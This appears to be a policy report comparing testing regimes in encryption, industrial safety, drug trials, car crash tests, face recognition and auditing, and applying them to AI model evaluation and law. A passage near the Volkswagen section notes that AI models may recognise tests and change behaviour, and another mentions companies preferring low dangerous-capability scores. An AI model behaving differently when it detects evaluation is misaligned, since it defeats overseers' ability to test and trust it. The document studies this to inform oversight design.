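A cryptographic module is the part of a product that encrypts data, such as a chip or a software library. US federal agencies that need encryption must use modules validated under a standard called FIPS 140. NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security set up the validation programme in 1995. Before that, each government office had to assess encryption products for itself, according to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Cryptographic Module Validation Program Management Manual* (2025).

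The requirements come from one public international standard and the test methods from another. For each requirement, the methods give a statement that must be true of the module, the evidence the vendor must supply, and instructions for the tester. NIST can change the evidence requirements and the instructions. NIST's *Test Evidence Workstream* sorts the tester's work into reading the vendor's documents, inspecting the source code, and running the module.

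The vendor chooses and hires an accredited laboratory to test its cryptographic module. If the module passes, the laboratory sends a report to NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, which ask the laboratory about anything unclear and then issue a certificate.

A laboratory may not test a module if it designed or built any part of the module, wrote the original design documents, or has a stake in it. The laboratory may explain the requirements to the vendor at any time and compile some of the required paperwork from the vendor's existing documents. The rule separates testing the product from making it, but doesn't cover who writes the test.

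When a test doesn't obviously fit an unusual module, the laboratory can send NIST a written question, preferably without trade secrets so that NIST can publish the answer. Unlike a conversation between two engineers, this leaves a record, but it is slow. NIST suggests sending a reminder if no answer has come within a month. UK AISI would have finished most of its tests of a new AI model by then.

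The vendor chooses and pays the laboratory, which gives the laboratory a reason to be lenient. NIST counters this by reviewing the reports and penalising laboratories that submit non-compliant modules. Its handling of complaints looks weaker, because when a competitor or an academic challenges a validation, NIST first asks the laboratory that ran the test whether the complaint has merit, then reviews its answer. Failures are also hard to see, because a laboratory can help the vendor fix a faulty module before reporting anything.

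### Industrial safety systems

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic systems that prevent accidents, such as the sensor, controller and valve that shut down a chemical reactor when the pressure gets too high. It sets four safety integrity levels. For systems that operate only in emergencies, level 1 allows failure in up to one emergency in ten, while level 4 allows it in fewer than one in 10,000.

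Stuart Nunns, an engineer at ABB, explains that the team that builds the system usually also plans and runs its tests. Someone outside the team then carries out a functional safety assessment, which examines whether the evidence shows that the system is safe enough. How far outside the team the assessor must be depends on the stakes. Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments* reproduces the standard's table, summarized below for the design and construction of a system.

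| Safety integrity level | Who may assess the system |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | A person with no responsibility for the work |
| 2 | Such a person, or a separate department |
| 3 | A separate department, or a separate organisation |
| 4 | A separate organisation |

Where the table gives two options, the standard favours the more independent one if the company has little experience with similar designs, the design is complex, or the technology is new.

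Omron's *Is there any correlation between the level of independence required* quotes a note in the standard that lets a company use its own staff as the "separate organisation" if they have separate management and resources from the developers. The rules also vary between industries. According to ABB's *Functional Safety Assessments*, a related standard for chemical plants and similar sites doesn't tie the assessor's independence to the stakes.

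### Drug trials

A drug company designs and pays for the trials of its own drug. It writes the protocol, which specifies the patients, the doses and the main outcome, such as deaths within a year. After an ethics committee approves the protocol, doctors at hospitals and clinics treat the patients and record what happens. The company analyses the results and submits them to a regulator. Statisticians at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can rerun the analysis on individual patients' data.

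The company therefore has more control over the test than an encryption vendor does. Four rules limit how it can use that control once the trial starts.

The first is registration. US law requires companies to enter most trials in a public database within 21 days of the first patient joining, and leading medical journals ask for registration by the time that patient joins. The entry names the main outcome, so readers can see if the company later reports a different one or never reports the trial.

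The company also has to fix its analysis plan before it learns which patients received the drug. The plan covers complications such as patients who stop taking their pills. ICH E9, the international guideline on trial statistics, favours counting all patients in the group they were randomly assigned to, whether or not they finished the treatment. That would have ruled out the reading study's method of dropping struggling pupils only from the programme group.

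In a blinded trial, the patients and doctors don't know who is getting the drug, so their hopes can't affect how they report or judge symptoms.

Many large trials have an independent data monitoring committee, which reviews the results while the trial is running and can recommend stopping it if the drug is clearly harmful or clearly works. The company appoints and pays the members but doesn't see how the treatment and control groups compare. If it did, it could stop the trial when chance happened to favor the drug. If a company checked for an effect at the usual 5% level after each fifth of the patients, and stopped as soon as it found one, a useless drug would show a "significant" effect about 14% of the time.

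A company can follow all these rules and still choose a question that favours its drug, for instance by comparing it with too low a dose of a competing drug. The FDA can reduce this risk by agreeing in writing to the design of an important trial before the trial starts.

### Car crash tests

Euro NCAP, a consumer safety organisation whose members include governments and motoring clubs, publishes its test protocols and gives cars up to five stars. Accredited laboratories run the crash tests.

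A carmaker, a Euro NCAP member or a third party can nominate a model for testing. Whoever nominates it is the sponsor, who pays and normally picks the laboratory. But Euro NCAP's *Vehicle Selection, Specification, Testing and Retesting Protocol* (2025) forbids more than three tests in a row of the same make at one laboratory. "Make" means the brand name on the car, so a manufacturer with four brands could still send twelve models in a row to the same laboratory.

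Other rules stop carmakers from supplying a specially prepared car. Euro NCAP picks the test cars at random, either at the factory or from a list of vehicle numbers that the maker provides (*The Car Selection Explained*). The cars have to match the ones on sale, and Euro NCAP records and publishes the version of the software the driver sees. If a test car contains a prototype part, the test has to be repeated, normally at the maker's expense, and the maker loses the right to supply such a list for its next two models. Meta's customised Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena was equivalent to a car with prototype parts, but the leaderboard had no such penalty at the time.

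Carmakers can send staff to watch the test. Staff who think the laboratory has set something up wrongly can ask for a change, but they may not touch anything that affects the result. The Euro NCAP secretariat settles disagreements, and laboratories can eject anyone who interferes twice (Euro NCAP, 2026). These rules let carmakers contribute what they know about the car without taking over the test.

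A carmaker that gets an unexpectedly bad result can ask for another test only if it has found the cause, pays for the work, and agrees to fix both new cars and those already sold. A retest therefore costs far more than trying another prompt on an AI model, and a higher score reflects a change that customers receive.

The designer and the testers aren't fully separate. ADAC, a German motoring club, is a member of Euro NCAP and also runs one of its accredited laboratories.

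### Face recognition

NIST designs and runs its own face recognition tests. Developers send it their software, which NIST runs millions of times on photographs they have never seen. Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018) reports that these include visa photos, mugshots, selfies and images of child exploitation. Patrick Grother, who led the work, told the magazine that unseen images are the "gold standard" because they reduce "the opportunities to cheat".

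NIST keeps its face recognition test images strictly secret. When developers asked for examples of the image types, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) replied "In short, no" in *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions*, adding that the properties of visa and passport photos were already widely known. NIST is much more open about its test procedure. For the video footage test in *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024*, it published a draft test plan for public comment and let developers take part for free.

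NIST also makes it hard to enter many versions and publicise only the best. Under its *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test*, developers cannot enter anonymously, and NIST will publish their results under their names. In several of the tests, a developer can submit only one version every four months, according to NIST's programme page. At that rate, Meta would have needed more than eight years to submit the 27 private versions it had on Chatbot Arena in March 2025.

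This arrangement avoids the elicitation problem that makes AI tests hard to hand over, because developers, who know their software best, tune it on their own images before submitting it. They also run it on a few sample images from NIST. In a 2017 competition, NIST required its own run on those images to produce exactly the same output as the developer's, so a mismatch would expose a faulty installation.

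But this works only because face recognition companies want high scores. An AI company may prefer a low score on a test of dangerous abilities, in which case the tester can't rely on the company to submit its model in its strongest form. And as with FrontierMath's secret problems, outsiders can't check the hidden images for mistakes.

### What accreditation checks

Accreditation is an authority's formal recognition that a testing body is competent and impartial. Laboratories are usually accredited under the international standard ISO/IEC 17025. Assessors check that the staff know how to do the tests, that the equipment is calibrated, and that the laboratory can estimate the uncertainty in its results. They also look at its records, how it handles complaints and how it corrects mistakes. Laboratories usually have to show that they get similar results to other laboratories testing the same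 samples.

Some fields add their own requirements. ISO/IEC (2021) published a specification for laboratories that test cryptographic modules. In the FIPS 140 programme, individual testers must also pass an exam of about 100 questions and normally retake it every four years.

Laboratories are accredited for particular tests rather than for all their work. In March 2026, ADAC was not yet accredited to test speed assistance on the road. By July, a newer Euro NCAP list (2026) showed it as fully accredited for that group of tests.

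ISO/IEC 17025 doesn't require a laboratory to be independent of the company whose products it tests. A carmaker's own laboratory can be accredited if it identifies and controls threats to its impartiality. The standard also allows laboratories to run tests they designed, but a laboratory that invents a method has to validate it by showing that it is fit for its intended use. A laboratory that uses a published standard method only has to show that it can carry out the method properly. Of all these rules, the validation rule comes closest to addressing what happens when one team both designs and runs a test, and it requires more evidence rather than a second team.

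The standard ISO/IEC 17020 covers inspection, in which someone examines an item and often needs professional judgement to decide whether it is acceptable. Its 2012 edition defines three types of inspection body.

| Type | Connection to the items it inspects | Customers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Has no part in designing, making, selling, owning, using or maintaining them | Anyone |
| B | Is a separate unit of an organisation that does some of these things | Only its own organisation |
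| C | Belongs to an organisation that does some of these things, but need not be a separate unit | Its own organisation and others |

In a type C body, a person normally may not inspect an item they designed. An AI company's internal testing team could resemble type B if it were separate enough from the people who train the models, and a government institute could resemble type A. The types are based on how close an inspector is to the product, so an inspector of any type could also have written the inspection method.

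### Separate from the product or from the test

These rules suggest that other fields care more about separating a product's tester from its maker than about separating a test's designer from the person who runs it. The five regimes support the second half of that claim better than the first.

Makers of encryption modules, cars and face recognition software don't run the tests on their products. But an industrial company's own engineers test the safety system they built, and a drug company designs the trial, pays the doctors who run it and analyses the results before anyone else.

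Different groups design and run the tests for encryption modules and, with exceptions such as ADAC, for cars. In drug trials, doctors follow a protocol that the company wrote, but the company also hires and supervises them. For industrial safety systems and face recognition, one team both designs and runs the tests.

All five fields make someone other than the product's developers responsible for reviewing or scoring the result. For a low-stakes safety system, that person can be a colleague.

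When one organisation both designs and runs a test, the rules tend to remove either its stake in the result or its freedom to make changes. NIST can do both jobs for face recognition partly because it has no product in the test. Drug companies do have a stake, so they must specify in advance which outcome they will measure and how they will analyse it. In industrial safety, the team doing both jobs keeps its stake and much of its freedom, so the reliability of the test depends almost entirely on the assessor.

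Five regimes are too few to establish a general rule, and an industry's use of an arrangement doesn't prove that the arrangement works.

### When governments do the testing themselves

Stein and colleagues, whose framework Thurnherr and colleagues adapted, made a broader comparison of nine regimes, eight in the United States and one in the EU. The regimes cover aircraft, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, credit ratings, large online platforms, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors.

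The comparison splits testing into developing the test, collecting the evidence and judging it. Public bodies did more of all three where a failure could badly hurt outsiders, where the risks were poorly understood, where checking a company's claims was expensive, and where testers needed sensitive information. They also did more in industries with only a few large companies.

In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three steps. For cybersecurity at nuclear plants, public bodies and companies both collect evidence, but public bodies judge it. For radio devices, private testers collect and judge the evidence, while the government only checks the testers. A public body would struggle to test so many kinds of device.

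US estimates show that government testing takes many more staff. Stein and colleagues scaled these estimates to an industry with $25 billion in revenue, their figure for US generative AI in 2024.

| Regime | Public staff working on tests and audits | Scaled to a $25 billion industry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aircraft | 1,800 | 600–900 |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 |
| Cybersecurity at nuclear plants | 40 | 1,250–2,000 |
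| Cybersecurity of power grids | Under 30 | 250–400 |
| Credit ratings and similar products | 30 | Under 30 |
| Radio devices | Under 30 | Under 30 |
| Company accounts | Under 30 | Under 30 |

From this they conclude that a country like the United States might need hundreds of public employees to test advanced AI. They call the estimates rough, and they reached the highest one by multiplying a group of 40 people by between 31 and 50. The AI industry has also grown much larger since 2024, though staffing needs may depend more on how many models companies release than on how much they earn.

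The comparison of staff numbers shows where governments do the work, but not how efficiently they do it or whether they should. Stein and colleagues argue that public bodies hire more slowly and are less flexible than private testers, although they didn't measure how much longer government tests take, how much more they cost per product, or whether they catch more faults.

It also doesn't establish where AI belongs. On a scale from 1 to 3 that averages scores for seven conditions, including the risks and the market, company accounts score 1.43 and nuclear cybersecurity scores 2.66. AI's range is 1.7 to 2.86, from slightly above credit ratings to above nuclear cybersecurity.

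Stein and colleagues recommend that governments be directly involved in tests that need access to a model's inner workings or address critical risks such as national security. Private testers could handle standard benchmarks under public supervision. In several of the industries, public bodies did the early work and used what they learned to write clearer guidelines. Private testers could then take over some of the work.

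### What depends on a stable product

Most of these regimes depend on the product staying the same between testing and use. A FIPS 140 certificate covers a specific version of a module, and any change outside the official process invalidates it. This is awkward even for encryption, because fixing a security flaw changes the module. In slides for a conference on encryption software, Lawlor (2025) advises vendors to plan for revalidation. He says an automated process meant to keep up with frequent software updates is still in its pilot phase.

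With an AI model, much more can change after a test. The company may release a different version from the one tested, as OpenAI did with o3, or someone may run the same model in a new harness that changes what it can do.

A standard test also has to stay useful long enough to justify writing the standard and training laboratories to apply it. In May 2025, the FIPS 140 programme still used requirements from 2012 and test methods from 2017. Car testing changes faster. In Bodyshop Magazine's *Euro NCAP announces overhaul of testing procedures*, Euro NCAP's secretary general said that the organisation re-examines its rating criteria every three years, and Euro NCAP (2025) called the 2026 changes the largest since it introduced its overall rating in 2009. The best AI score on SWE-bench Pro more than tripled in eight months, so a benchmark like that could become too easy before its first three-year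 review.

The most important difference may be how much the tester has to adapt the test. A laboratory can crash two very different cars into the same barrier at the same speed, but an AI tester can't follow a published protocol so closely because elicitation differs from one model to the next. ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation could still show that a testing team keeps good records and controls its conflicts of interest, but it would be harder to show that the team can elicit the best performance from a model nobody has tested before.

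Drug trials are a better guide here, because researchers have to design a new trial for each drug. Public registration and a fixed analysis plan can work without a stable test, as long as people commit to them before seeing the results. Hidden test items and limits on repeated entries could also work for fast-changing products, though someone would have to keep replacing the items.

The functional safety standard is unusual in that it includes guidance for new technology, which is to use a more independent assessor. This guidance is hard to follow in AI because the people who understand a new model best are usually the ones who built it.

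## When has outside testing failed in other fields, and what repaired it?

Boeing's 737 MAX, Enron's accounts and Volkswagen's diesel cars all passed their official checks before the public learned of their serious problems. Lawmakers changed the rules after each failure, but it is hard to tell how well the new rules worked because nobody kept a comparison group under the old ones. Four economists did have a comparison group when they changed the hiring and pay of pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

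### Boeing's 737 MAX

Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. Both had new software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down in certain conditions. MCAS relied on one sensor on the outside of the plane, although the plane had two such sensors. In both crashes that sensor gave false readings, and MCAS kept pushing the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

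The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft in March 2017, but Boeing's staff had done part of the work. The FAA lets some of a manufacturer's employees check designs against its rules on its behalf. At Boeing they are called authorised representatives, and in this role they are supposed to represent the FAA, not their employer.

The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) documents four instances in which representatives failed to do so:

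- In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS switched on unexpectedly, and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Four representatives knew about this, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.
- In 2013, a representative agreed to a plan to describe MCAS as an addition to an older system. Boeing staff feared that calling it new would mean more certification work and more pilot training.
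- In 2016, a representative raised concerns inside Boeing about faulty sensor data and about MCAS switching on repeatedly, both of which contributed to the crashes. Boeing didn't properly address the concerns, and the representative didn't take them to the FAA.
- In 2017 and 2018, a representative knew that Boeing was delivering planes with a broken warning light for disagreement between the two sensors, and didn't tell the FAA.

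Some of this was within the rules. Boeing had no duty to share the simulator result, for example. Boeing also had the necessary expertise, since one of its employees had identified the danger about two years before the first crash. But a warning would have disrupted that employee's own company's schedule. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who answered had perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about what would happen to them if they reported it.

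Giving all the work to FAA staff might not have been enough, because the FAA also made mistakes. Its managers sometimes sided with Boeing against the agency's technical experts. In March 2016, FAA officials let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, unaware that Boeing had approved a more powerful version of the software hours earlier.

The FAA also knew about the conflict of interest before it certified the plane. It had already found Boeing's representatives acting in the company's interest, and in a settlement that took effect in January 2016 it barred the two most senior people in the programme from advocating for Boeing. According to the House Committee, similar problems continued through the certification of the 737 MAX.

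Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, and Republican members called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But much of the report's evidence comes from Boeing's own emails and meeting notes, which are hard to dismiss as partisan.

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers still employ the representatives, but the FAA has to approve each one. Nobody may forbid the representatives to talk to FAA staff, and managers who interfere with their work face penalties. Manufacturers also have to tell the FAA about any system that can change a plane's flight path without a pilot's command, which would have covered MCAS. For critical features, the FAA has to check the assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates the safety findings.

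Congress made it easier for the representatives to speak up, but Boeing still paid their salaries. In February 2024, an expert panel set up under the Act reported that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for retaliation against the representatives, but that some remained, particularly in decisions about pay.

### Enron's auditor

Companies listed on US stock exchanges must have an outside firm audit their accounts. The energy company Enron used Arthur Andersen. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, weeks after admitting that it had overstated its profits for several years.

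In 2000, Enron paid its auditor, Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services, so an honest but unwelcome audit could have cost Andersen more than the audit fee. A committee of Enron's board reported in February 2002 that Andersen had also charged $5.7 million for advice on deals with partnerships that distorted Enron's accounts. Andersen then audited the accounts that included those deals. An AI evaluator would be in a similar position if it helped a company build a model's safeguards and then tested them.

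The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bans auditors from selling certain services to the companies they audit, including bookkeeping, designing financial computer systems, valuing assets, internal auditing, management, investment advice and legal services. The Act also makes a committee of independent directors, rather than the managers who prepare the accounts, responsible for hiring the auditor.

Before the Act, accounting firms had largely policed each other. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board replaced this arrangement. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the Board as a private, nonprofit corporation that decides who may perform audits, investigates them and sets fines. It inspects the firms with the most listed clients every year and the others at least once every three years.

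The company still pays its auditor and can keep the same firm indefinitely. Three former heads of the US financial regulator had asked Congress to make companies change auditors regularly, but Congress required only the partner in charge to change.

Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of credit ratings that suggests who pays a rating agency matters even without consulting work. Two agencies rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more where the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

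### Volkswagen's diesel cars

In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that recognised the official emissions test. The software used clues such as the position of the steering wheel, which barely moves when a car runs on laboratory rollers. It ran the pollution controls fully during the test and cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

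In Europe, a carmaker could choose which country's authority would approve a new model, and it chose and paid the technical service that tested the car. This gave technical services a reason to be lenient, but the cars would have passed even at a completely independent laboratory, because the official procedure would have produced the same clean exhaust readings there. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy between laboratory and road emissions by driving cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment.

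The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* therefore added checks on cars already on sale. Each member state must test at least one vehicle for every 40,000 it registered the previous year, and never fewer than five. A country that registers two million vehicles a year must test at least 50. Because cars of the same model are nearly identical, even one test can expose a fault in thousands of them. The European Commission can also test cars itself and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per vehicle.

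According to European Accreditation's *Approval of motor vehicles*, the regulation was also meant to make the original testing more independent. It brought in stricter assessment of technical services, with accreditation as one option, but carmakers still commission these services. Separate EU rules introduced emissions tests on the road, which are harder for software to detect.

Some AI models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, a possibility Anthropic raised about its simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident. Volkswagen's engineers had to write the software that recognised the test, but an AI model could learn to recognise tests and change its behaviour during training without anyone at the company intending it, so a ban on deliberate cheating wouldn't be enough.

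### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, factories in Gujarat with a high potential to pollute have had to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visits in three different seasons, measures pollution in the air and water, and reports to the state's pollution regulator.

The system had safeguards. Auditors needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. A firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and could lose its certification for a false report. Yet factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors were probably inventing their readings.

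Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system in and around Gujarat's two largest cities. They randomly assigned half of a provisional list of 633 plants to the new system, then removed plants that turned out not to need an audit. This left 233 plants under the new system and 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

- **Random assignment.** The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
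- **Central payment.** The auditor received a fixed 45,000 rupees from a common fund instead of a fee from the plant. This was enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- **Repeat checks.** Staff from engineering colleges measured the same pollutants at the same places for a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that this could happen but not where.
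- **Incentive pay.** In the second year, the half of the auditors whose readings best matched the repeat checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed the same.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made unannounced checks at plants under the old system. They found that 59% of readings for particles in smoke were above the legal limit, while in the ordinary auditors' reports only 7% were. Most of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, between 75% and 100% of it.

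| | Old system | New system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Auditors' particle readings just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' particle readings just under the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Extra share of readings within the limit according to auditors, compared with the colleges (all pollutants) | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

The new system therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Around 30% of plants filed no audit report in a given year, which could have distorted the comparison. When the researchers adjusted for this, the estimated reduction fell only from 23 percentage points to 19.

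The result doesn't seem to be due to better auditors volunteering for the new system. Some firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. These firms reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at plants under the new system. That comparison uses only the auditors' reports. When Duflo and colleagues measured the gap between auditors' and colleges' readings within the same firms, the gap was also smaller under the new system, but the difference was no longer statistically significant.

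About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. On one common measure of water pollution, that would be a drop of about 43 milligrams per litre, compared with a limit of 30. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

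The emissions result is weaker than the result on false reporting. It depends partly on extremely high readings from a few plants under the old system, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces the effect from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. The researchers argue that those readings were genuine, because the plants had bad records and their other samples were also dirty. The share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, an increase that could be due to chance.

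The dirtiest plants seem to have made nearly all the reductions, probably because they had the most to fear from an honest report. When its own inspectors found pollution more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened to close the plant or cut off its power in over 70% of cases. It did so in under 10% of cases when pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit.

### Why nobody knows which change worked

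Every plant under the new system received all four changes, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Testing every combination would have taken 16 groups of about 30 plants each, and Duflo and colleagues considered their sample too small even to test each change separately.

They also expected the changes to depend on one another. An auditor who is paid more but never checked can go on inventing readings. If plants still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency still brings in work, even with some checks. And an auditor assigned at random may still skip the measurements if the fee doesn't cover them. Paying evaluators from a common fund, which people have also proposed for AI, would copy only one of the changes.

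Auditors under the new system reported higher pollution from the start, a year before the incentive pay began, so the other three changes probably had some combined effect. Reported pollution at their plants rose by another 0.26 standard deviations when the incentive pay started. This suggests the incentive also had an effect, but something else could have changed at the same time, since the researchers didn't randomly assign when it started.

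The repeat checks may also have worked by themselves. After the colleges checked one of an auditor's plants under the old system, that auditor reported more accurately on other plants under that system, even though the plants still chose and paid the auditor.

### Who chooses, who pays and who rechecks

The reforms addressed different weaknesses.

| Reform | Who chooses the tester | Who pays | Who rechecks | Can the product or its maker recognise the test? |
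| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US aviation law, 2020 | The manufacturer, with FAA approval | The manufacturer | The FAA, with more information | Not addressed |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Independent directors of the company | The company, but it can't buy the banned services | A new overseer inspects audits | Not addressed |
| EU vehicle regulation | The carmaker | The carmaker | National authorities and the European Commission | Less easily, with checks on cars in use and separate road-test rules |
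| Gujarat experiment | The researchers, at random | A common fund | Engineering colleges | Audits yes, repeat checks no |

All three laws strengthened rechecking, but none stopped the company from paying its tester. Only the Gujarat experiment changed who paid. It cost about $1,300 per plant, including the plants' spending on cleaner equipment, and the researchers tentatively estimated the benefits at $7,300. These figures don't show that rechecking was the wrong remedy, because it may have produced much of the benefit in Gujarat too. For Volkswagen, changing who paid would have done little unless the new tester had also gone beyond the official test.

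Gujarat's audits had a weakness similar to the one Volkswagen exploited in emissions tests. Plants under both of Gujarat's audit systems knew when the auditor was coming and could run their pollution controls properly that day. The repeat checks were unannounced, so they were harder to prepare for.

### Few testers and no agreed true value

Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other industries. AI testing differs from pollution auditing in two relevant ways.

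AI has far fewer qualified testers than Gujarat had auditors. The Gujarat experiment could draw on 42 audit firms in its first year and 34 in its second, and more firms wanted to take part than it needed. In AI, four leading companies used the same firm, Irregular, for security tests. With so few testers, a random choice might assign a biology specialist to a hacking test. A regulator would also hesitate to ban a bad tester if nobody could replace it. And whoever rechecked the results would probably come from the same small group, whereas the engineering colleges that did the rechecking in Gujarat never competed for work from the plants in the experiment.

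An AI tester may also need a long time to learn how a company's systems work. In such cases, the researchers suggest assigning an auditor for more than a year. That saves effort but gives the auditor and the company more time to become close.

The other difference is that pollution has a value that two competent teams can measure with the same equipment, while an AI model's measured ability depends on how well the tester elicits it. For example, a change of harness nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. If a repeat check used the weaker harness, the tester who got the higher score would count as inaccurate under Gujarat's pay formula. Testers would learn to use whatever settings the rechecker was likely to use, which could hide dangerous abilities in tests meant to find them.

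Repeat checks could still catch some problems in AI testing. A second team can confirm from the logs that the runs took place, rerun an attack that supposedly worked, or look for failed tasks that the first team left out. These checks would deter testers from inventing results, which seems to have been a large part of the problem in Gujarat. They would do less to show whether an honest tester had tried hard enough.

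More accurate tests may also change little if nobody acts on the results. In Gujarat, plants only slightly above the limit faced little risk from an accurate report, and their pollution hardly changed.

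## What do AI laws require of those who test models?

Gujarat's regulator could close a polluting factory, though it rarely did so for small breaches. The European Commission has a similar power over the most capable AI models. US states rely more on published reports, fines and registers of approved auditors. In late 2026, the US federal government had only a voluntary accord and several proposals.

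The table covers four laws and the EU's official code of practice, all adopted by December 2026, though some duties start later. None of them appears to require one organisation to write a test and another to run it. An independent verification organisation (IVO) is a body that a government has licensed or designated to check AI systems against stated criteria.

| Measure | Who designs the test | Who runs it | Who chooses and pays the tester | Who sees the result | Who can act on it |
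| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Commission's own tests | The Commission or its experts | The Commission or its experts | The Commission | The Commission | The Commission |
| EU Code of Practice | The company and outside evaluators | The company and outside evaluators | The company | The Commission, and sometimes the public in summary | The Commission |
| California SB 813 | The IVO | The IVO | Usually the company, if it wants an assessment | No rule on individual results | The state can suspend the IVO, and courts can consider its audit |
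| California AB 1405 | No test required, only rules for auditors | A registered auditor checks internal controls | Usually the company | The company | The state can strike off the auditor |
| Illinois SB 315 | The company | The company or evaluators it invites, with an auditor checking compliance | The company | The company, and the public in summary | The state's Attorney General |

### Auditing the plan or testing the model

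An auditor can check whether a company followed its safety plan, while an evaluator can test how the model behaves. If a law requires only an audit, the company can still design its own tests.

From January 2027, Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires the largest developers of advanced models to publish a safety framework, which is a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. From 2028, each must also hire an outside auditor every year. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes the audit as a check of compliance with the law's section on frameworks, while Akerman, another law firm, describes it as a check on whether developers are "actually adhering to their stated protocols".

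Auditors will certainly read about a model's risks, because the framework has to cover them, but reading a company's risk assessment is different from repeating its tests. Some summaries make the audit sound more ambitious than that. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, for example, describes auditors as "examining model risks and mitigations".

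Suppose a company's plan promises to run a hacking test with a basic harness and to add safeguards if the model scores above 25%. The model scores 13%. An auditor confirms that the company ran the test with the promised harness and recorded the score correctly, so the company has complied. Yet the same model might score 38% with better memory settings, as GPT-5.6 Sol did on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. The auditor could recommend a better harness, but checking compliance doesn't require anyone to try one.

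An audit of the plan can catch a company that promised to monitor tests live and didn't, which no score would reveal. It also goes out of date more slowly than a test result. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, published in November 2026 by Kalkar and three colleagues, argues that a finding about one version of a model shouldn't carry over to the next. It cites a release tracker that puts the average gap between the leading companies' models at about two months. At that rate, a yearly test of one model would miss about five of every six, while a safety plan can cover them all.

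According to Wilson Sonsini, the developer must give the Illinois auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents the developer has published. That duty falls on the developer, but a vendor such as Irregular may hold some of the logs. Kalkar and colleagues describe a similar problem in Michigan, where state auditors asked the unemployment agency for data about an automated system. The agency depended on the system's outside developer for the data and failed to provide it completely or on time.

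The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer beyond its fee, and the fee can't depend on the result (McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*). The developer must publish a "high-level summary" of the report within 30 days. Only the Attorney General can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. These fines are small for companies of this size, so a critical summary may worry them more.

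### Europe's power to run its own tests

Since 2 August 2026, Article 92 of the EU's AI Act has let the Commission test a general-purpose AI model itself. The Commission can do so when a company's documents don't show whether the company is complying with the Act, or to investigate a large-scale risk, for instance after a warning from the EU's panel of independent scientists. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, and appoint outside experts independent of AI developers.

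The Commission can then order the company to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. If a company breaks the rules or refuses access, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

One public body, the Commission, can therefore design the test, run it, judge the result and impose the consequences. This gives the company a clear body to answer to, which Bovens calls a forum, and the Commission has no model of its own to protect. But its staff could still make the mistakes any team can make when it writes and runs a test alone. A company can challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice, although judges are not well placed to spot a poor test harness.

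Article 55 of the EU AI Act makes developers responsible for routine testing. Companies whose models pose a "systemic risk", meaning roughly the most capable ones, must evaluate them with standardised, up-to-date methods. The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, explains how to meet this duty. Signing it is voluntary, and Meta refused in 2025, but a company that doesn't sign still has to comply with the Act in some other way.

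Companies that sign the Code's safety chapter agree that qualified, independent outsiders, as well as their own staff, will test their models. They must give these evaluators enough access, information and time, and may not store or analyse the evaluators' test queries without permission.

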